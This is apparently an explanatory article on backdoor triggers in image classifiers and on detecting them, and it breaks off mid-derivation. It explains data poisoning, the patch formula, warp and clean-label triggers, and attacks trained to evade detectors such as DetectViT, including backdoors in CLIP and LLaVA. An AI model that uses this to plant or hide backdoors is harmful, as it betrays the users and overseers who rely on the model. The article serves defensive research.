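# Detecting backdoor triggers in images by their pixels and frequencies

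## Backdoors, triggers and the places where a defender can look

A backdoor in an image classifier is a learned rule that makes the model give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever a certain pattern or image change, called the trigger, is present. The rest of the time, the model behaves normally. Many papers call this a trojan. The most studied method is to poison the training data by altering some of the training images, but someone who holds the finished model can also write a backdoor into its weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described one of the earliest backdoor attacks in *BadNets*. They were worried about users who pay someone else to train a model, or download one ready-made, because training is expensive.

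A backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, but only on a model that has learned it. It differs in both respects from an adversarial example, which is a small change computed for one particular image to fool an ordinary model. A defender against backdoors can therefore look for the learned rule in the model or for the trigger in the images. In the images, the defender can check for pixels that are out of place or for an unusual frequency spectrum. The spectrum describes the picture as a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness up to changes from one pixel to the next.

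### A white square on a traffic sign

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, repeated the BadNets attack on a public set of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes and 35,288 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Their trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, where it would not cover the sign. They picked a target class at random, put the square on some of the training images and changed their labels to that class. The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data made up of these altered images, ranged from 10% to 20% across their experiments.

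Then they trained the network in the ordinary way. Training rewards the network for matching the labels, and the altered images have little in common except the square and the label, so the network learns to associate the square with that label.

The backdoored network classified 96.51% of the clean test images correctly, about the same as the 96.83% for the same network trained on clean data. With the white square added, it classified 97.40% of the test images as the target class.

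A buyer who tests the model on their own photographs will see the first of those figures but not the last, because none of the photographs has the square on it. Gu and colleagues had already found this with handwritten digits, where the backdoor raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also showed that the trigger can be a physical object. They trained a detector for American road signs to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, and the backdoor worked on 90.3% of the stop signs in their test set. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

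### The patch formula

Most triggers of this kind fit one formula:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean image, p is the pattern and x' is the image that carries the trigger. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. For the white square, m is 1 on 16 pixels and 0 on the other 1,008. Values in between mix the two. With m = 0.2, a grey pixel of brightness 100 under a white pattern of brightness 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

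The target class, usually written t, appears in the label, not in the formula. The attacker wants a model f with f(x) = y for a clean image x of class y and f(x') = t for the same image with the trigger.

Subtracting x from both sides gives x' − x = m · (p − x), and this difference is the only evidence the attack leaves in the image. It is large when the mask is strong and the pattern contrasts with the pixels it covers, and it vanishes when a white square is placed on white sky. The defender never has x, so every detector that works on the image alone has to compare x' with what clean images generally look like.

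### Kinds of trigger

A visible patch, such as the white square or the Post-it note, is strong, small and always the same. A faint pattern uses a low value of m instead. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) tests one patch both opaque and blended in at a weight of 0.2. A faint pattern can also cover the whole picture, like the cartoon cat among the triggers that Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*.

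*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image by shifting its existing pixels slightly along a smooth field, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched a little. The patch formula does not describe this because there is no added pattern p. Warping is also hard for people to notice. In the paper's inspection test, they mistook 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, against 8.7% of the patched images and 1.4% of the blended ones.

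A natural object can also serve as the trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a pair of reading glasses. A face-recognition model misidentified different people wearing them as the target person, while another pair of glasses had no such effect. If someone wears the glasses in front of the camera, the photograph is unedited and has no pasted edge to find. If software pastes the object into the photograph instead, Zeng and colleagues group it with the patches.

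More exotic triggers include faint wave-like stripes and a reduction in the number of colours (*ArcGen*, 2025). Some attackers also vary the trigger from image to image, so there is no fixed pattern to search for. According to *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), these varying triggers require more access, such as control of the training algorithm, and fixed patterns remain the more realistic threat when the attacker is an insider with access only to the data.

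### Whether the label gives the attack away

The white-square attack is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered images to the target class. The wrong labels are a second clue besides the trigger, because anyone who checks can see that a stop sign is labeled as a speed limit sign. In a clean-label attack, the labels of the altered images stay correct, typically because the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. According to Nguyen and Tran, this gets the images past people who inspect the labels. An early example is the attack in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), which used the wave-like stripes.

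Whether the attacker changes the labels should matter less to a defender who inspects pixels or frequencies than to one who compares images with their labels. Once the model is in use it does not matter at all, since incoming images have no labels. But in *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority had tested only against dirty-label attacks, mostly with simple visible patches. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about 20% of the papers used the larger and harder ImageNet-1K.

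### Three places to look

The training set gives a defender the most information. A defender there has the images and their labels, can compare each image with thousands of others in its class, and can train a model on the data to see how it responds. But the poisoned images may be few. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* uses poisoning rates from 5% to 50%, which makes detection easier. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the data, and about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%. On that dataset, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images would raise about 6,000 false alarms to find at most 50 poisoned images.

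Defenders often have only the finished model, not its training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme of the American intelligence agencies, explain that the programme concentrated on this case because organisations so often take models from vendors and public repositories. The defender's access still varies considerably. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, assume access to the weights but need only those of the last layer, and no images. In *DeBackdoor* (2025), the defender receives the model as an executable program, with a few clean images for validation. In both settings, the defender has to judge the model without having seen a triggered image. A common approach is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small input change that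 makes the model assign many images to one class.

The defender's last chance to detect a trigger is when an input reaches the model. At that point the defender has one unlabelled image, usually little time, and a model that may return only predictions. But the image must contain the trigger for the attack to work, and it makes no difference whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the weights.

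A few clean images are useful at all three points, because a defender needs to know what is normal before calling anything abnormal. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted clean set as a standard assumption in the field. By their count, nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it, so few inspect the data before training.

Wang and colleagues considered scanning inputs for triggers but chose to inspect the model instead, because a trigger can have any shape and can be as small as a few pixels in a corner. This is a strong objection to searching for a particular pattern, but a weaker one to searching for a side effect that many patterns share. Zeng and colleagues argued that high-frequency traces are such a side effect. Much of the case for inspecting images depends on how common these side effects are and whether an attacker can avoid them.

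### Counting hits and false alarms

Take an invented test with 100 triggered images, none of which truly belongs to the target class, and 900 clean ones.

| | Model answers with the target class | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images | 97 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean images | 20 | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen label, here 97 of 100, or 97%. It does not depend on the detector. The detection rate is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Papers often call these last two the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

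None of these figures gives the chance that an alarm is right, which depends on how common triggers are. In the table, 90 of 135 alarms, or two in three, are right. If only one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, the same detector run on a million images would raise 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. A false alarm rate that looks small in a paper can therefore make a detector unusable in a system that handles many images.

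Some papers do not state the false alarm rate, but readers can often calculate it. Zeng and colleagues report the detection rate D and the overall accuracy A on test sets that are half clean and half triggered, so A is the average of D and the share of clean images that pass. The false alarm rate is therefore 1 + D − 2A. For the white square on CIFAR-10, they give D = 90.50% and A = 94.10%, so the false alarm rate is 2.3%.

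All of this assumes a fixed threshold, but most detectors give each image a score, and someone chooses how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more triggers and raises more false alarms. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of detection rate plotted against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If two triggered images score 0.9 and 0.6 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the triggered image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two detectors with the same AUC can still have very different detection rates at the very low false alarm rates that matter in practice.

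When a defender scans models instead of images, detection rates are shares of models. Yu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%. Because these rates count models, they are not directly comparable to detection rates for images.

### Two meanings of "spectral"

The word "spectral" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. It can refer to the frequencies of an image, which Zeng and colleagues compute with the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool of JPEG compression. It can also refer to the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly data vary along their main directions. In this second use, the data are the model's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes for each image before producing an answer, and a "spectral signature" is a direction in which the poisoned images stand out from the rest.

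A single paper can use "spectral" in both senses. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend "spectral/activation filters" for cleaning a training set, where the word refers to a model's internal features, and later describe certain triggers as "spectral-domain encodings", where it refers to image frequencies. An image with an ordinary frequency spectrum can still produce very unusual features inside a model that has learned its trigger.

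## Searching the pixels for a trigger

The simplest tests for a trigger need no model. A defender with a labelled training set can average all the images of one class, pixel by pixel, and look at the result. The photographs differ, so they blur into a smooth average, but a patch in the same corner of many of them stays sharp.

### What a trigger does to the class average

In a hypothetical class of 5,000 images, 500 (10%) carry a trigger. At any one pixel, brightness varies across images with a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. The pixel's average over all 5,000 images has a standard error of 60/√5,000, or about 0.85 levels.

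If 10% of a class's images are poisoned with a patch that raises a pixel by 130 levels, the class mean at that pixel rises by 0.10 × 130 = 13 levels. That is about 15 standard errors, far too much to be chance. A faint pattern that adds 16 levels raises the mean by only 1.6 levels, or about 2 standard errors. By chance, 5% to 6% of pixels shift that far, which is more than 50 pixels in a 32 by 32 image.

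In general, the shift in standard errors is ρ · Δ · √n / σ, where ρ is the poisoning rate, Δ the change the trigger makes to the pixel, n the number of images in the class and σ the standard deviation. The poisoning rate therefore matters as much as the strength of the trigger. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, the strong patch shifts the mean by only 1.3 levels, which makes it harder to detect than the faint pattern was with 500.

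These figures hold only if the defender knows the mean of the clean class exactly, which is rarely the case. If the defender estimates it from 100 trusted images, the estimate has a standard error of 6 levels, so the patch's 13 levels are only about 2 standard errors. Without any trusted images, the defender can still look for a hard-edged square in an otherwise smooth average. This may work for a patch, but not for a smooth pattern, which has no edges.

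A faint pattern over the whole picture gives the defender many weak clues, and adding them up helps. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, so a thousand pixels provide far fewer than a thousand independent clues. The backgrounds of mislabelled images also shift the mean. Suppose the other classes are 20 levels brighter at some pixel because they show sky where this class shows road. If 10% of the images labelled as this class are mislabelled, the mean at that pixel rises by 2 levels. This is a larger shift than the faint pattern causes, so it draws the defender's attention to the sky instead of the pattern.

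### Odd images and repeated patterns

A suspicious average does not show which images are poisoned. One could measure each image's distance from the class average by summing the squared differences over all pixels. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels with the same standard deviation of 60, this sum averages about 3.7 million. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels, each raised by 130 levels, adds about 270,000, or 7%. The faint pattern of 16 levels, spread over all 1,024 pixels, adds almost the same amount. The sum can easily vary by more than 7% between clean photographs, so a clean picture of snow may well have a larger sum than a poisoned image.

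Nearest neighbours can do better against a dirty-label attack, since the images most similar to a mislabelled stop sign may all be stop signs. This depends on images of the same class resembling each other pixel by pixel. That is plausible for cropped traffic signs but much less so for dogs, because two dog pictures may look similar mainly because both show grass.

The defender can also look for content that repeats. If 500 images contain the same block of 16 pixels in the same place, someone probably put it there. Pure white and pure black blocks are an exception because overexposed skies and black borders also repeat, and this exception includes the white square from the traffic-sign attack. A blended pattern produces no exact repeats because it mixes with each image, and a warp adds no content. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude that many classical data-cleaning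 tools work on patches that the attacker reuses but struggle when the trigger varies from image to image.

All these tests need many labelled images. A single incoming image may well contain a sticker or a bright logo for innocent reasons, and whether that object is a trigger depends on how it affects the model's output.

### SentiNet: pasting the suspicious region onto other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses the model itself to find the suspicious region of an image and then test that region. It needs the image, access to the model's internal gradients, a set of clean images (100 in the paper's tests) and an inert pattern such as random noise.

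1. The model classifies the image. The detector also splits the image into segments, classifies those, and keeps the two most confident other classes.
2. Grad-CAM, a standard tool for explaining predictions, produces a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the predicted class. The detector keeps everything above 15% of the maximum. It also makes versions from which it subtracts the areas that support the other two classes, so that a face, for instance, drops out and the trigger next to it remains.
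3. The detector pastes the remaining region onto the clean images and counts how many of them now receive the class of the original image.
4. It pastes the inert pattern onto the same images in the same shape, and records how confident the model remains.

The fourth step is needed because a large harmless region also changes predictions by covering up whatever was underneath. Noise of the same size has a similar effect in that case. A trigger changes most predictions, while noise in its place changes few. The decision rule uses both numbers. Chou and colleagues needed no examples of attacks to set it, since they plotted the numbers for clean images, fitted a curve along the outer edge of the points, and flagged any image too far beyond the curve.

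In a test on a backdoored face-recognition model, 368 of 400 triggered images fooled the model, and SentiNet detected 365 of these (99.2%). It raised one false alarm on 400 clean images. On a road-sign detector whose trigger was a yellow flower, it caught 85.0% of the successful attacks, with a false alarm rate of 13.1%. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a coarser heat map, so the cut-out included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower. Both detection rates exclude triggered images on which the attack failed. This is reasonable, but it makes them hard to compare with rates over all triggered images.

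The SentiNet paper estimates that the method takes 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for segmentation. This assumes a faster implementation of one step than the one used in the paper. The paper on Februus, the next method, gives a figure of about 23 seconds for SentiNet.

SentiNet assumes that the trigger is one small connected region that works on any image. When a trigger covers the whole picture, the cut-out may cover most of it too. Pasting that cut-out onto a clean image replaces nearly all of it, so the model would predict the cut-out's class even if it came from an ordinary photograph. Noise of the same size also ruins the prediction, so the results resemble those for a large harmless object. Chou and colleagues also found that an attacker who can alter the entire image can forge the heat map, although one limited to a small area could only shift the heat near that area.

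### Februus: removing the region from every image

A self-driving car must classify a road sign even if the image seems suspicious. For such cases, *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) cleans every image before the model classifies it. Februus also takes the Grad-CAM heat map of the predicted class, but it covers the hottest region with a neutral colour and fills the gap using a generative adversarial network. This second network is trained on unlabelled clean images to fill holes of any shape with plausible content. The backdoored model then classifies the repaired image.

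The defender has to decide how much of the image to remove. Doan and colleagues chose once for each task, taking the largest region they could remove and restore while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out images. Restoring the region matters because removal alone reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, on German and Belgian traffic signs and on a set of faces, with triggers such as a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a shirt. Before cleaning, the attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets. Afterwards it was 0.25% on CIFAR-10, 0.12% on the Belgian signs and zero on the other two. The method also slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, from 96.78% to 95.13% on the German signs, from 97.04% to 95.60% on the Belgian ones, and by less on the other two datasets. The process took between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image.

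Februus has no decision rule, so it has no detection rate or false alarm rate. Its operator doesn't have to choose an alarm threshold, but also never learns that someone is attacking the system.

Februus did less well against a backdoor that reacts to the trigger only on certain people's faces, where it lowered the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. When the trigger was a Post-it note covering a quarter of the sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy on the repaired images dropped to 80.61% because the second network had to fill in too much of the picture. If a trigger covers the whole image, removing all of it leaves nothing to restore the image from, and removing only the hottest part leaves the rest of the trigger in place.

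### Cognitive Distillation: the smallest part that keeps the prediction

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, dropped the assumption that the trigger itself is small. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough for the model to produce the same output. It does this by finding a mask m that minimises

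‖f(x) − f(x_cp)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m), where x_cp = m · x + (1 − m) · δ

Here m is the defender's own mask, not the attacker's mask from the patch formula, and it has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The defender keeps a pixel where m is 1 and replaces it with a random colour δ where m is 0, drawing a new δ at each optimisation step. The first term penalises any change in the model's output f. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it favours masks that keep little of the image. The third, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and discourages ragged masks. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

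An ordinary photograph of a dog needs a fairly large mask because the model relies on much of the dog, whereas a triggered image needs a mask only large enough to keep the trigger. The defender therefore flags an image when its mask adds up to less than a threshold. To set the threshold for incoming images, the defender computes masks for a small set of trusted images and places it γ standard deviations below their average sum. If the clean masks' sums averaged 400 with a standard deviation of 80, and γ were 2, the threshold would be 240, and an image whose mask added up to 150 would be flagged.

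Huang and colleagues tested the method on eight triggers that cover the whole image, including warps and colour filters, and the masks were small and scattered for all of them. To check whether the model ignored the rest of the trigger, they built poisoned training images that kept only the part under the mask, about 40% of the picture, with clean pixels everywhere else. Models trained on these images responded to the full trigger about as reliably as models trained on the full trigger. So the model seems to learn whichever part of a trigger is easiest, however large the trigger is.

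They tested 12 attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%, with six model architectures, on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a 200-class part of ImageNet. The average AUC was 96.45% on the training sets and 94.90% on the test sets. Eleven of the fourteen combinations behind these averages were on CIFAR-10, where the method averaged 95.6%, compared with 84.6% for a detector based on image frequencies. Results for single attacks on CIFAR-10 training images ranged from 88.96% to 99.17%. The method did worst on two triggers that cover the whole image, one that imitates a visual style and one that is a smooth pattern designed to have little high-frequency content.

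An average AUC doesn't give a false alarm rate, and there is reason to expect false alarms because a small mask means only that the model decided on little evidence, which can happen without a backdoor. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to models trained on photographs of celebrities, the smallest masks picked out unpoisoned images where the model used a shortcut, such as predicting gender from blond hair or heavy makeup.

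The method also takes a lot of computation, because each image needs its own optimisation and the model has to run forwards and backwards at every step. It assumes that the model relies on a small part of the trigger, so it misses a whole-image trigger if the attacker manages to make the model depend on most of it. Huang and colleagues tried three attacks designed to evade the method and found that the attacker had to give up some attack success or stealth to evade it even partly.

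### Patch processing: dropping and shuffling tiles

The results so far come from the methods' own inventors, who tested mostly on small images and older networks. Newer measurements exist for patch processing, a method for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square tiles and relate them to one another much as a language model relates words. Researchers call the tiles patches, which are easily confused with patch triggers.

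Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, noticed that dropping or shuffling tiles of an image affects clean and triggered images differently. When a few random tiles are dropped, a transformer usually still recognises a clean image, but a patch trigger tends to stop working. When the tiles are shuffled, the model no longer recognises the object, but a trigger spread over the whole picture tends to keep working.

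The detector repeatedly applies each kind of damage to the image and counts how often the predicted class changes. It flags the image if dropping changes the class more often than the 90th percentile for a set of clean images, or if shuffling changes it less often than the 10th percentile. The defender needs fewer than 1,000 clean images and access only to the model's predicted classes. STRIP and SCALE-UP, two detectors that disturb the image in other ways, make the same kind of comparison.

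The repetition is necessary. If each trial drops a tenth of the tiles and the trigger fits inside one tile, a single trial has a 10% chance of removing it. Twenty trials have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of removing it at least once.

*BackdoorIDS* and *DetectViT* (both Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured patch processing again on attacks against more recent models. These include CLIP, which matches images with text, and LLaVA, which describes images and answers questions about them. The table gives the original results for the standard transformer and a selection of the newer results.

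| Reported in | Model or data | Trigger | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Patch | 90.1% | 0.5% |
| | German traffic signs | Patch | 94.9% | 1.2% |
| | TinyImageNet | Patch | 95.8% | 35.3% |
| | CIFAR-10 | Reflection over the image | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| | German traffic signs | Reflection over the image | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| | TinyImageNet | Reflection over the image | 90.9% | 12.3% |
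| *BackdoorIDS* | CLIP, transformer version | Patch | 83.0% | 26.8% |
| | CLIP, convolutional version | Patch | 63.1% | 31.8% |
| | LLaVA, image captions | Faint pattern over the image | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| *DetectViT* | Small transformer, Caltech-101 | Patch | 90.6% | 18.4% |
| | Small transformer, TinyImageNet | Patches | 87.6% | 21.4% |
| | CLIP, transformer version | Patch | 87.0% | 26.8% |

The method's main weakness is false alarms. Doan and colleagues wrote that it wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on transformers, but their own figure for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is 35.3%. Part of the problem is that each of the two percentile thresholds can flag up to 10% of the clean calibration images, so together they can flag up to 20%. Rates above 20% suggest that the damage affected the test images differently from the images used to set the thresholds, or that the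 later papers used other settings.

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang and colleagues report that filtering with patch processing reduced the attack success rate on CLIP from 99.99% to 16.44%. But accuracy fell from 61.39% to 45.69%, counting every flagged clean image as an error.

The newer figures warrant caution because both papers introduce competing detectors, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The papers also report slightly different detection rates, but identical false alarm rates, for what looks like the same attack on CLIP. *DetectViT* omits patch processing from its LLaVA test as inapplicable, because a caption has no class label that could change, but *BackdoorIDS* reports a result for it. Either way, patch processing is of little use for captions.

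Processing took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per image in *DetectViT*. In *BackdoorIDS* it ranged from under 0.1 seconds for small networks to 15 seconds for LLaVA.

Patch processing can detect a trigger that covers the whole image, but only if the trigger still works after shuffling. A reflection apparently does, perhaps because pieces of it still work in the wrong places. If a trigger depends on the arrangement of the whole picture, shuffling could disable it, and the image would then behave like a clean one.

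Doan and colleagues also used the method to clean training data without any trusted images. They trained on the suspect data for 50 epochs, removed every image whose class changed even once under dropping or failed to change even once under shuffling, and trained again. For patch triggers, this cut the attack success rate to about the level of guessing, and the transformers lost at most about 1% accuracy. Convolutional networks lost more, up to 10.68% for one model on TinyImageNet, because the filter removed too many clean images.

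### Finding the region in the attention maps

*DetectViT*, by Huang and colleagues, also looks for the region that drives the prediction, but uses the transformer's attention weights to find it. These weights measure how much each tile contributes to the model's summary of the image. Every layer has several sets of them, called heads, which normally focus on different parts of the image.

A patch trigger draws nearly all heads to the same spot, so the first score measures how much the heads overlap. A faint whole-image trigger makes some heads spread out over many tiles and others narrow down to a few, so the second score measures this unevenness. The detector flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on 64 to 128 clean images, which may come from an unrelated dataset.

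The method detected 100% of the triggered images in the patch attack against CLIP, with a false alarm rate of 0.17%. For the faint pattern against LLaVA, it detected 96% with a false alarm rate of 3%, while the overlap score alone detected none. The method adds negligible computation because the model already computes its attention weights. The false alarm rate depends on the clean images used to set the thresholds, and it rose to 8.52% on CLIP when these were food photographs.

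Huang and colleagues also let the attacker train the LLaVA backdoor to keep the second score low. Detection fell to zero, and the attack success rate fell from 99% to 35%. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress these signals without destroying the attack. This conclusion is somewhat overstated, since an undetected attack that works about a third of the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

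## What a trigger does to an image's frequencies

A faint pattern spread over a whole picture is hard to detect from the pixels because photographs normally differ so much from one another. They differ far less in their fine detail than in their broad areas of light and dark, so the pattern can be easier to detect in the high frequencies, which represent fine detail.

### The discrete cosine transform

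For a grey image of N by N pixels, the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform (DCT) is

D(u,v) = w(u) · w(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ I(x,y) · cos[π(x + ½)u/N] · cos[π(y + ½)v/N]

I(x,y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, and x, y, u and v run from 0 to N − 1. The weights are w(0) = √(1/N) and w(k) = √(2/N) for k > 0.

The product of the two cosines is a wave pattern the size of the image, with u half-waves from left to right and v half-waves from top to bottom. The coefficient D(u,v) is large and positive if the image brightens and darkens in step with this pattern, large and negative if it does the opposite, and near zero if the two are unrelated. D(0,0) is N times the image's average brightness.

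With these weights, the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. This total is the image's energy, which the transform only redistributes. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) uses weights half as large, as do Zeng and colleagues. That makes every coefficient a quarter as large but doesn't change the shape of the spectrum.

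A single row of pixels needs only one of the cosines. The table gives the coefficients for a row of eight pixels whose brightness rises from 10 to 80 in steps of 10, and for the same row with the fourth pixel set to 255.

| Half-waves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth row | 127.3 | −64.4 | 0 | −6.7 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fourth pixel at 255 | 203.3 | −43.5 | −99.3 | −66.5 | 76.0 | 87.4 | −41.1 | −105.9 |

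The smooth row has nearly all its energy in the first two coefficients. Adding one bright pixel raises the magnitude of the highest-frequency coefficient from about 0.5 to about 106.

The discrete Fourier transform also splits the row into frequencies, but it uses both sines and cosines, so it gives each frequency a strength and a position. It treats the row as if it repeated forever, with 10 following 80. That jump from 80 to 10 isn't in the picture, but it adds high frequencies. The smooth row's highest-frequency coefficient has a size of 14.1 when the transform is scaled to preserve total energy. The DCT treats the row as mirrored at its ends, so 80 follows 80 and there is no jump. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found a bright cross in the Fourier spectra of most photographs and attributed it mainly to borders that do not match.

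### Why photographs have little high-frequency power

The power spectrum S(f) is the average squared size of the coefficients at frequency f, where f = √(u² + v²) for the DCT. In photographs, S(f) falls steeply as f increases. Frank and colleagues explain that neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours, and a few low-frequency waves are enough to describe a smooth area. Only sudden changes such as edges need high-frequency waves, and edges take up a small part of most pictures.

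On average, the power falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency leaves a quarter of the power. *Pattern theory* derives this law from self-similarity. People take photographs from all distances, and moving closer makes everything in view larger, so an enlarged photograph has much the same statistics as any other. If enlarging doesn't change the statistics, the band of frequencies from 8 to 16 must hold as much power as the band from 16 to 32. The second band contains four times as many coefficients, so each has only a quarter of the power.

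Measurements mostly agree with an exponent of 2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope of about −2 for 12,000 patches cut from a standard collection of photographs. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for fifteen parts of one picture. But Randono measured a slope of about −3 on STL-10, a collection of small photographs (96 by 96 pixels). Backdoor research uses similarly small images, so the exponent of 2 may not hold for the data used to test detectors.

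The power law can hold even after an image is heavily altered. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which Ruderman turned every grey pixel in a set of photographs either black or white and found that the exponent hardly changed. A defender who checked only the slope of the spectrum could therefore miss a trigger that reduces the number of colours, even though it alters nearly every pixel.

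### Adding a trigger adds its spectrum

The DCT is linear, which means that the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. If an attacker adds a pattern t to an image x, then

DCT(x + t) = DCT(x) + DCT(t)

In the row of eight pixels, the pattern is a single pixel with value 215 on a black background, since 40 + 215 = 255. Subtracting the first line of the table from the second gives exactly that pixel's spectrum.

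An opaque patch complicates detection because it also removes whatever it covers, so the pattern it adds differs from image to image even though the patch is always the same. The trigger's coefficients can also partly cancel the photograph's. In the table, the bright pixel reduced the size of one half-wave's coefficient from 64.4 to 43.5. Cancellation is common at low frequencies, where the photograph has large coefficients. At high frequencies the photograph's coefficients are small, so the sum comes mostly from the trigger.

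### Four causes of high-frequency traces

Zeng and colleagues compared the average frequency spectra of images with and without triggers, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. All eight triggers they examined added strong high-frequency components. They found the same effect in images of German and Chinese traffic signs. Averaging thousands of images can reveal a difference too small to see in any one of them, so these results don't show that a detector can find these components in a single image. Zeng and colleagues identify four causes of the added high frequencies.

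Local patches have sharp edges. A jump from grey to white between two adjacent pixels takes many waves to build, including very short, high-frequency ones. Triggers of this kind include the white square, a pasted object and a change limited to a few scattered pixels.

The second cause is the mixing of unrelated images. When an attacker stamps a watermark on a photograph or blends in another picture, neighbouring pixels no longer match as well. This explains the trace left by a watermark, which has hard edges, better than the trace left by blending. Suppose the attacker blends two unrelated photographs at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and both follow the same 1/f² law. The mixture's average power is then 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 times the original at every frequency above zero, so high frequencies gain nothing relative to low ones. The trace that Zeng and colleagues saw from the blended cartoon cat probably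 comes from the cat's sharp outlines.

Some triggers are noise-like perturbations optimised to be too faint for people to notice. Their values change from pixel to pixel, largely independently of the picture, and most of their energy is at high frequencies.

The fourth cause applies to triggers that a generative adversarial network (GAN) produces, such as an artificial smile on a face. A GAN starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it step by step. The one Frank and colleagues studied turns 100 numbers into a 1024 by 1024 pixel image. Each time the network doubles the size, it has to fill in the missing pixels. If it copies the nearest pixel, the row 10, 20 becomes 10, 10, 20, 20, and such abrupt steps have more high-frequency content than a smooth slope.

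To test this explanation, Frank and colleagues trained one network three times on photographs of bedrooms, each time with a different way of filling in the pixels. Copying pixels left the strongest traces, and smoothing the copies over more neighbours left weaker ones. They tested only GANs available by 2020, and newer kinds of image generator may leave different or fainter traces.

### How visible a known pattern is

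We can calculate how much easier a pattern is to detect at a high frequency than at a low one if the defender knows the pattern t exactly and only has to decide whether it is present. Suppose also that the coefficients of clean images vary independently, each following a normal distribution with variance S(f), and let x(f) be the image's coefficient at frequency f minus its average over clean images.

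The same problem arises in the search for gravitational waves. Schutz, in *Introduction to the Analysis of Low-Frequency Gravitational Wave Data*, explains that for a given false alarm rate, the best test compares how probable the data are with the signal and without it. For normal distributions, this comes down to a weighted sum:

G = Σ x(f) · t(f) / S(f)

Dividing by S(f) gives little weight to frequencies at which clean photographs vary a lot. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* (Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of weights to calculate how well an ideal observer could tell malignant from benign lesions in simulated scans.

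The rest takes three steps:

1. For clean images, G averages zero. The pattern adds t(f) to each coefficient, so it raises the average of G by Σ t(f)²/S(f).
2. Each term of G has variance S(f) · t(f)²/S(f)² = t(f)²/S(f). The terms are independent, so the variance of G is also Σ t(f)²/S(f).
3. The visibility d is the rise in the average divided by the standard deviation. Squaring it gives

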